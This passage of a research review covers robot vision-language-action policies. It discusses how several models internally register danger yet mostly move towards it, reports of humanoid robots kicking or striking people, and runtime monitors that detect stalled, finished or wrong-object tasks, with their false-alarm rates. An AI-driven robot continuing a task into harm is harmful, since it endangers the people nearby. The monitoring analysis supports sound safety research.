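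In the vision and language parts of all three models, D rose as the harm approached and peaked when it became visible. The parts that generate movements responded less. Timing or motion could explain some of this response, because calm frames come from early in a video and harmful events often involve sudden motion. When Vo and Phung compared frames from the same second of the videos, the rise before the peak disappeared on one of the two video sets, but the peak remained. Matching frames for motion and changes in appearance reduced the difference in the vision and language parts to about a third. GR00T's language activations, however, remained unusual after the harm appeared, even when the comparison also matched elapsed time and the type of danger.

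The team then examined the first movement each model predicted when the harm appeared and at the end of the video. It rebuilt the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simplified simulation and calculated

R = (d₀ − d₁) / m,

where d₀ and d₁ are the gripper's distances from the danger before and after the movement, and m is how far the gripper moved. R is 1 for a movement straight towards the danger and −1 for one straight away. Movement towards the danger was the most common response for all three models on one video set and for two on the other. The exception was X-VLA, which moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often on the second set.

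Vo and Phung suggest that a model may continue its task by default even when it registers danger internally. The evidence fits this view, but it also fits a simpler explanation. In many of these videos, the harm probably occurs where the robot is already working, so an arm that continued its task would move towards the harm whether or not the network had registered it. Vo and Phung didn't measure the direction of movement in calm frames, so they can't show whether danger changed it.

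The instruction "Complete the household task" also makes the result harder to interpret because it names no particular task. A similar instruction, "do something", led Jang and colleagues' policies to carry out default tasks. A stronger test would use an ordinary instruction and pair each harmful scene with a harmless one in which the gripper and the object were in the same positions. If the policy's first action were identical in both scenes, its internal response to the harm would have had no visible effect on that action.

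### What is known from physical robots

The evidence on damage from task errors comes almost entirely from simulation. The exceptions are Chen and colleagues' physical tests of hazardous instructions and a small real-arm test in *SafeVLA-Bench*, in which the robot also completed its task unsafely in some runs. Neither study measures how often a deployed robot causes damage because it mistook its task.

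News reports describe robots hitting people, but the causes are unclear. In June 2026, Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reported that a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a child in the stomach during a demonstration in Xinjiang, China. The child wasn't seriously hurt. Earlier that year, another G1 lost its balance and struck a man in the face, causing bleeding. The loss of balance suggests a motor problem. The report doesn't establish what task the robot that kicked the child was performing or what controlled it.

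Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* describes two more cases. In September 2026, a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration but did not injure him. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a robot made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. According to the article, programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could explain the Russian robot's movements. None of these four incidents can be counted as a task error by a VLA policy without records of what each robot was supposed to do and how its movements were generated.

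Home robots have also had limited opportunity to make such errors unsupervised. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X's household humanoid, NEO, can do only basic chores by itself when its first owners receive it. For an unfamiliar job, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee who controls the robot remotely. Cooking is unavailable at first. That restriction avoids some of the most dangerous tasks, but refusing requests to cook wouldn't by itself prevent a robot from turning on the stove during another chore.

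## Detecting a finished, stalled or mistaken task during a run

Software that detects a task error during the run could stop the robot before it does much of this damage. The gate that compares an instruction with an empty one works only before the robot moves, and TRUST checks the policy's text, so a robot that is mid-task needs other monitors.

Most VLA policies provide little information that software could use to detect a finished, stalled or mistaken task. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers per step, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper, and has no output for marking a task as finished. Its demonstrations also don't cover the time after a task is finished.

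Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *HISTEVE 1.0* that a VLA agent playing Minecraft leaves a subtask unfinished if it stops too early, and wastes actions and may undo its progress if it stops too late. A robot that carries on after closing the lid on the soup, for example, might open it again. If a planner issues the subtasks, a false "done" after a missed grasp can also make it move on to the next one, so that the robot closes the lid on an empty basket.

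### Deciding when a subtask is done

The simplest rule for returning control from the policy to the planner is a timer. Hu and colleagues compared three such rules in simulation. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Rule | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer (8 seconds) | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Planner's own time estimate | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |
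| Success detector | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |

The time estimate did worst, probably because a policy's speed varies. One missed grasp can double the time a command takes. The success detector was a vision-language model that also received data from the simulator, such as which objects were touching. Its prompt defined "pick up" as complete when the object touches the gripper and not the table, so the contact data nearly determined the answer.

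The detector's advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table. In the paper's memory experiments, what appears to be the same fixed-timer system scored 58.2% on long tasks, which would erase the difference. The 80.9% score for indirect instructions and its margin of error are both identical to those of the paper's best complete system, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

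Hu and colleagues tested corrupted completion signals in which each miss was independent of the last, so their results may understate the harm of missed completions. If errors are independent, a detector that misses a completion at half of its checks has only a 3% chance of missing it five times in a row. But if a real camera can't show whether a lid is shut, the detector may make the same error at every check.

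*From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another stopping rule, which needs no language model. The robot compares the current camera image with stored images from successful runs and stops when the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. The similarity is S = (r + 1)/2, where r is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the two images. Adding this rule alone raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 83.2% to 85.6%.

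That gain is puzzling, because LIBERO normally ends a run as soon as the task succeeds, and the paper doesn't explain how the team scored runs that the rule stopped. The measure also gives every pixel equal weight. An image of a can beside the basket could correlate strongly with an image of the can inside it, since nearly everything else in the two images is the same.

### A stop signal from the policy's own features

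*SEES* (2026) presents a system that splits long kitchen tasks into subtasks and retrains the policy on those that fail most often. To detect when each subtask ends, the team adds a small network, called a termination head, to a policy such as GR00T N1.5 and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The head takes the features the policy uses to generate movements. For each movement in a chunk, it outputs the probability that the subtask is complete.

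The training labels come from demonstrations in which the final frame of each subtask is known. The label rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a window of 32 frames centred on that frame. During a run, the software declares the subtask complete when the probability is at least 0.95 for three consecutive steps. With readings of 0.97, 0.96, 0.90, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97, it would do so at the sixth, because the 0.90 resets the count. It then discards the rest of the chunk and starts the next subtask. If the subtask is not declared complete before the step limit, it counts as failed.

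The team compared the head with Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model that judged after every chunk whether the subtask was complete. The test used 100 runs of two long tasks, with 243 subtask attempts. The simulator decided when to switch subtasks, so the runs were the same for both methods.

| Measure | Termination head | Vision-language judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes (macro-F1, which weights success and failure equally) | 94.0% | 59.9% |
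| False declarations of success | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Average timing error | 10.8 steps | 112.6 steps |
| First failed subtask correctly identified | 92.0% | 45.0% |

The comparison favours the head because it was trained on labelled demonstrations, while the judge had no training for this job. The head also needed three readings in a row, whereas a single "complete" from the judge apparently sufficed. If a judge wrongly answers "complete" in 1% of checks, independently each time, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 checks. Requiring two or three agreeing answers might have removed many of the judge's false "complete" answers.

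*SEES* cautions that the audit doesn't show that better stopping raises task success. Before retraining the policies, the team tried splitting tasks into subtasks and using the head. Success on familiar long tasks fell from 10.2% to 9.5% for GR00T N1.5 and from 20.4% to 17.6% for RLDX-1. The team thinks this happened because many of the subtasks had no counterpart among the short tasks in the training data. All of these tests were in simulation.

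The Minecraft detector gives a similar result against stronger models. It combines recent frames with the policy's internal features, and it was right on 86.3% of 4,674 test samples, half of which showed a completed subtask. GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 50.2% because it almost always answered "incomplete". It wrongly reported completion on only 3.7% of the incomplete samples but missed 95.8% of the completed ones. As in the *SEES* audit, only the specialised detector had been trained on this kind of data.

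### Comparing progress with the clock

A robot can also fail without ever reaching a point that looks like the end. Bhardwaj and colleagues detect such stalls with the linear probe that reads the remaining fraction of a run from π0.5's first language layer. Their score is

V(t) = p(t) − (1 − t/T),

where p(t) is the probe's reading at step t and T is the number of steps that a normal run takes. The term in brackets is the fraction of time left on the clock. Halfway through an expected 200 steps, the clock reads 0.5. If the probe reads 0.8, the gap is 0.3. The software raises an alarm the first time the gap exceeds a threshold δ.

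If progress stops, the gap grows by 1/T per step, so a robot that was on schedule triggers the alarm after about δT steps. With δ = 0.3 and T = 200, that is 60 steps. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but would also flag robots that are merely slow. For example, a robot that works steadily but needs 300 steps has a gap of 0.25 at step 150.

The team tested the method in simulation by adding noise, colour shifts, blur or an obstruction to the camera images partway through a run. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen disturbed run above a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. SAFE is a detector trained on labelled examples, and the last two methods measure how unusual the activations are.

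| Detector | Tasks used in training | Held-out tasks | Held-out disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall detector | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.960 |
| SAFE, simple version | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.894 |
| SAFE, version with memory | 0.836 | 0.838 | 0.857 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.778 | Not reported |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.775 | 0.719 | Not reported |

The stall detector did best on new disturbances without training on any disturbed runs, while the simple version of SAFE did best on new tasks. Both differences are only about as large as the variation between test splits. The test also measures how well a detector recognises disturbed images, which is not quite the same as recognising failed tasks.

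A policy that steadily completes the wrong task may never trigger this alarm, because the probe's reading hardly depends on the instruction. If π0.5 is asked for the apple but carries the pear to the plate on schedule, the probe's reading will match the clock throughout.

The team's second probe might catch this error because it stays near 1 when the named fruit doesn't match the scene, whereas V would be about 0.5 halfway through the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test this probe as a detector, and it would probably cause more false alarms because it is less accurate in normal runs.

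### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) trains its detector on whole runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. In the simple version, a small network g turns the policy's final-layer features e at each step into a number, a function σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

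Because the total can only rise, the alarm threshold must change over time. The team sets it from the scores of successful runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms. With α = 0.1, at most 10% of new successful runs should cross the threshold at any point during the run. This limit holds only if the new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which is doubtful for a new task or kitchen. The method also does not limit how many failures are missed.

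On tasks it was not trained on, the simple version of *SAFE* averaged an AUROC of 0.780 across three policies and two simulators. The best alternative, which compares the current features with those of past runs, reached 0.739. *SAFE* was not the best method for every policy, and it reached only 0.735 on OpenVLA. The team also tested it on real robots.

*SAFE* learns from outcomes, so it could in principle learn to detect a wrong task if its training data included runs where the robot smoothly fetched the wrong object, labeled "failure". Training mainly on dropped pots would give it no basis for flagging a robot that neatly delivers the wrong item.

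Other monitors use separate detectors for different kinds of failure. Sentinel, from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses sudden changes in the policy's planned actions to detect erratic behaviour and a vision-language model to detect steady movement that doesn't solve the task. Only the second check is relevant to a mistaken task. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms, since two detectors that each flag 5% of good runs could together flag up to 10%.

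*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines two signals and tests them on physical tasks. One works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements. The other more often catches policies that retry the same action endlessly or fall back on "default" actions that don't fit the scene. These default actions resemble what policies do without a usable instruction, but a default task can also fit the scene, as when a robot puts a bowl on a plate that nobody mentioned.

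### Checking for the wrong object or subtask

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CycleVLA*, check for these mistakes directly. They divide demonstrations into small subtasks, such as moving the gripper to an object or closing it, and fine-tune a policy to output two extra numbers with each movement. One is its progress through the current subtask and the other is a stop signal. A run then proceeds as follows:

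1. When progress reaches 0.9, GPT-5.2 receives images from a front camera and a wrist camera, along with the current subtask and the full list.
2. It predicts whether the subtask will succeed. The prompt also tells it to look for a gripper that is handling the wrong object or carrying out the wrong subtask.
3. If it finds no problem, the robot finishes the subtask and moves on at the stop signal.
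4. Otherwise, it names the earliest subtask that would restore what is missing. For a wrong object, that is usually the step of reaching for the target. The arm retraces its recorded movements to the start of that subtask.
5. The policy generates eight action chunks, and the robot executes the one closest on average to the others.

On LIBERO, this correction raised the success rate of a policy based on OpenVLA-OFT from 89.3% to 95.3%. A version built on π0.5 scored 86.0% on LIBERO-Plus, against 65.0% for ordinary π0.5. The gain was largest for noisy images (from 53.2% to 86.1%), followed by reworded instructions (from 65.7% to 96.7%). Part of the gain on reworded instructions may come from a language model rewriting each instruction as plain subtasks before the robot moves, rather than from catching errors.

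The physical tests address mistaken objects more directly. Without interference, a real arm succeeded in 41 of 45 trials with correction and 36 of 45 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The team then introduced an error into every trial, just before the check. In the hardest version, a person moved the target and put another object in its place, such as an eggplant where the gripper was about to grasp a grape. Across all tasks and types of error, the robot recovered in about 80% of trials.

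In these trials the policy had been heading for the right object until someone moved it. But a policy that tends to go for the usual object regardless of the instruction may make the same mistake on every retry. Choosing the most typical of eight action chunks could even make that mistake more likely. If seven chunks lead to the soup and one to the requested ketchup, the robot will go for the soup again, and after three retries the software lets it continue.

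### Inputs, labels and false alarms

The false signals in this table are not directly comparable, because a false signal from a stop rule marks an unfinished subtask as complete, while one from a failure detector flags a run that would have succeeded.

| Monitor | Input | Labels needed | False signals | Tried on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | Time | None | Not reported | Yes |
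| Planner's time estimate | Scene and command | None | Not reported | No |
| Hu and colleagues' success detector | Images, plus simulator data in simulation | None | Not reported | Yes, without simulator data |
| Zhang and colleagues' image matching | Camera image | Images of past successes | Not reported | No |
| *SEES* termination head | Policy features | End of each subtask | 3.3% false completions | No |
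| Tang and colleagues' detector | Policy features and recent frames | Completed and uncompleted moments | 14.0% false completions | No (Minecraft) |
| Stall detector | First-layer activations and time | Timed successful runs | Not reported at a fixed threshold | No |
| *SAFE* | Final-layer features | Success or failure of each run | Limited by the chosen α | Yes |
| CycleVLA | Two camera views and predicted progress | Subtask boundaries | About 10% of runs | Yes |

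Only the success detector and CycleVLA explicitly compare the scene with the requested subtask. Both depend on a vision-language model, which can misread the image, and on a planner having chosen the right subtask.

### What happens after an alarm

Ma and colleagues tested CycleVLA by ending each run at the first predicted failure. Success fell from 89.3% to 79.7%, so the model had flagged about one in ten runs that would otherwise have succeeded. They suggest that asking a model to predict failure biases it towards reporting one. When the robot instead retried after a predicted failure, success was 95.3%.

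*RESCUE* (2026) argues for judging monitors this way, together with the intervention that follows an alarm. It restores saved points in a run and measures whether the task can still be recovered from each one, and how much effort that takes. An accurate alarm is of little use if it comes too late for any available response to help.

Early alarms can also be hard to interpret. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that used the full activations gave earlier warnings on two LIBERO suites, but 29–38% of its alarms came before the simulator recorded the start of the failure. Some of these may have been real warnings, and others false alarms in runs that later failed for another reason. For a monitor using a smaller set of named features, the share was 7–21%. In a small test on a real robot running π0.5, the paper's chosen monitor had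 an AUROC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.64–1.00) and flagged 13% of successful runs.

For some tasks, retrying after a correct alarm doesn't fix the failure. CycleVLA returns the arm to an earlier position but leaves the objects where they are, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes movements can be reversed. If the subtask is to pour coffee, for example, a check at 90% progress comes after most of the coffee has been poured.
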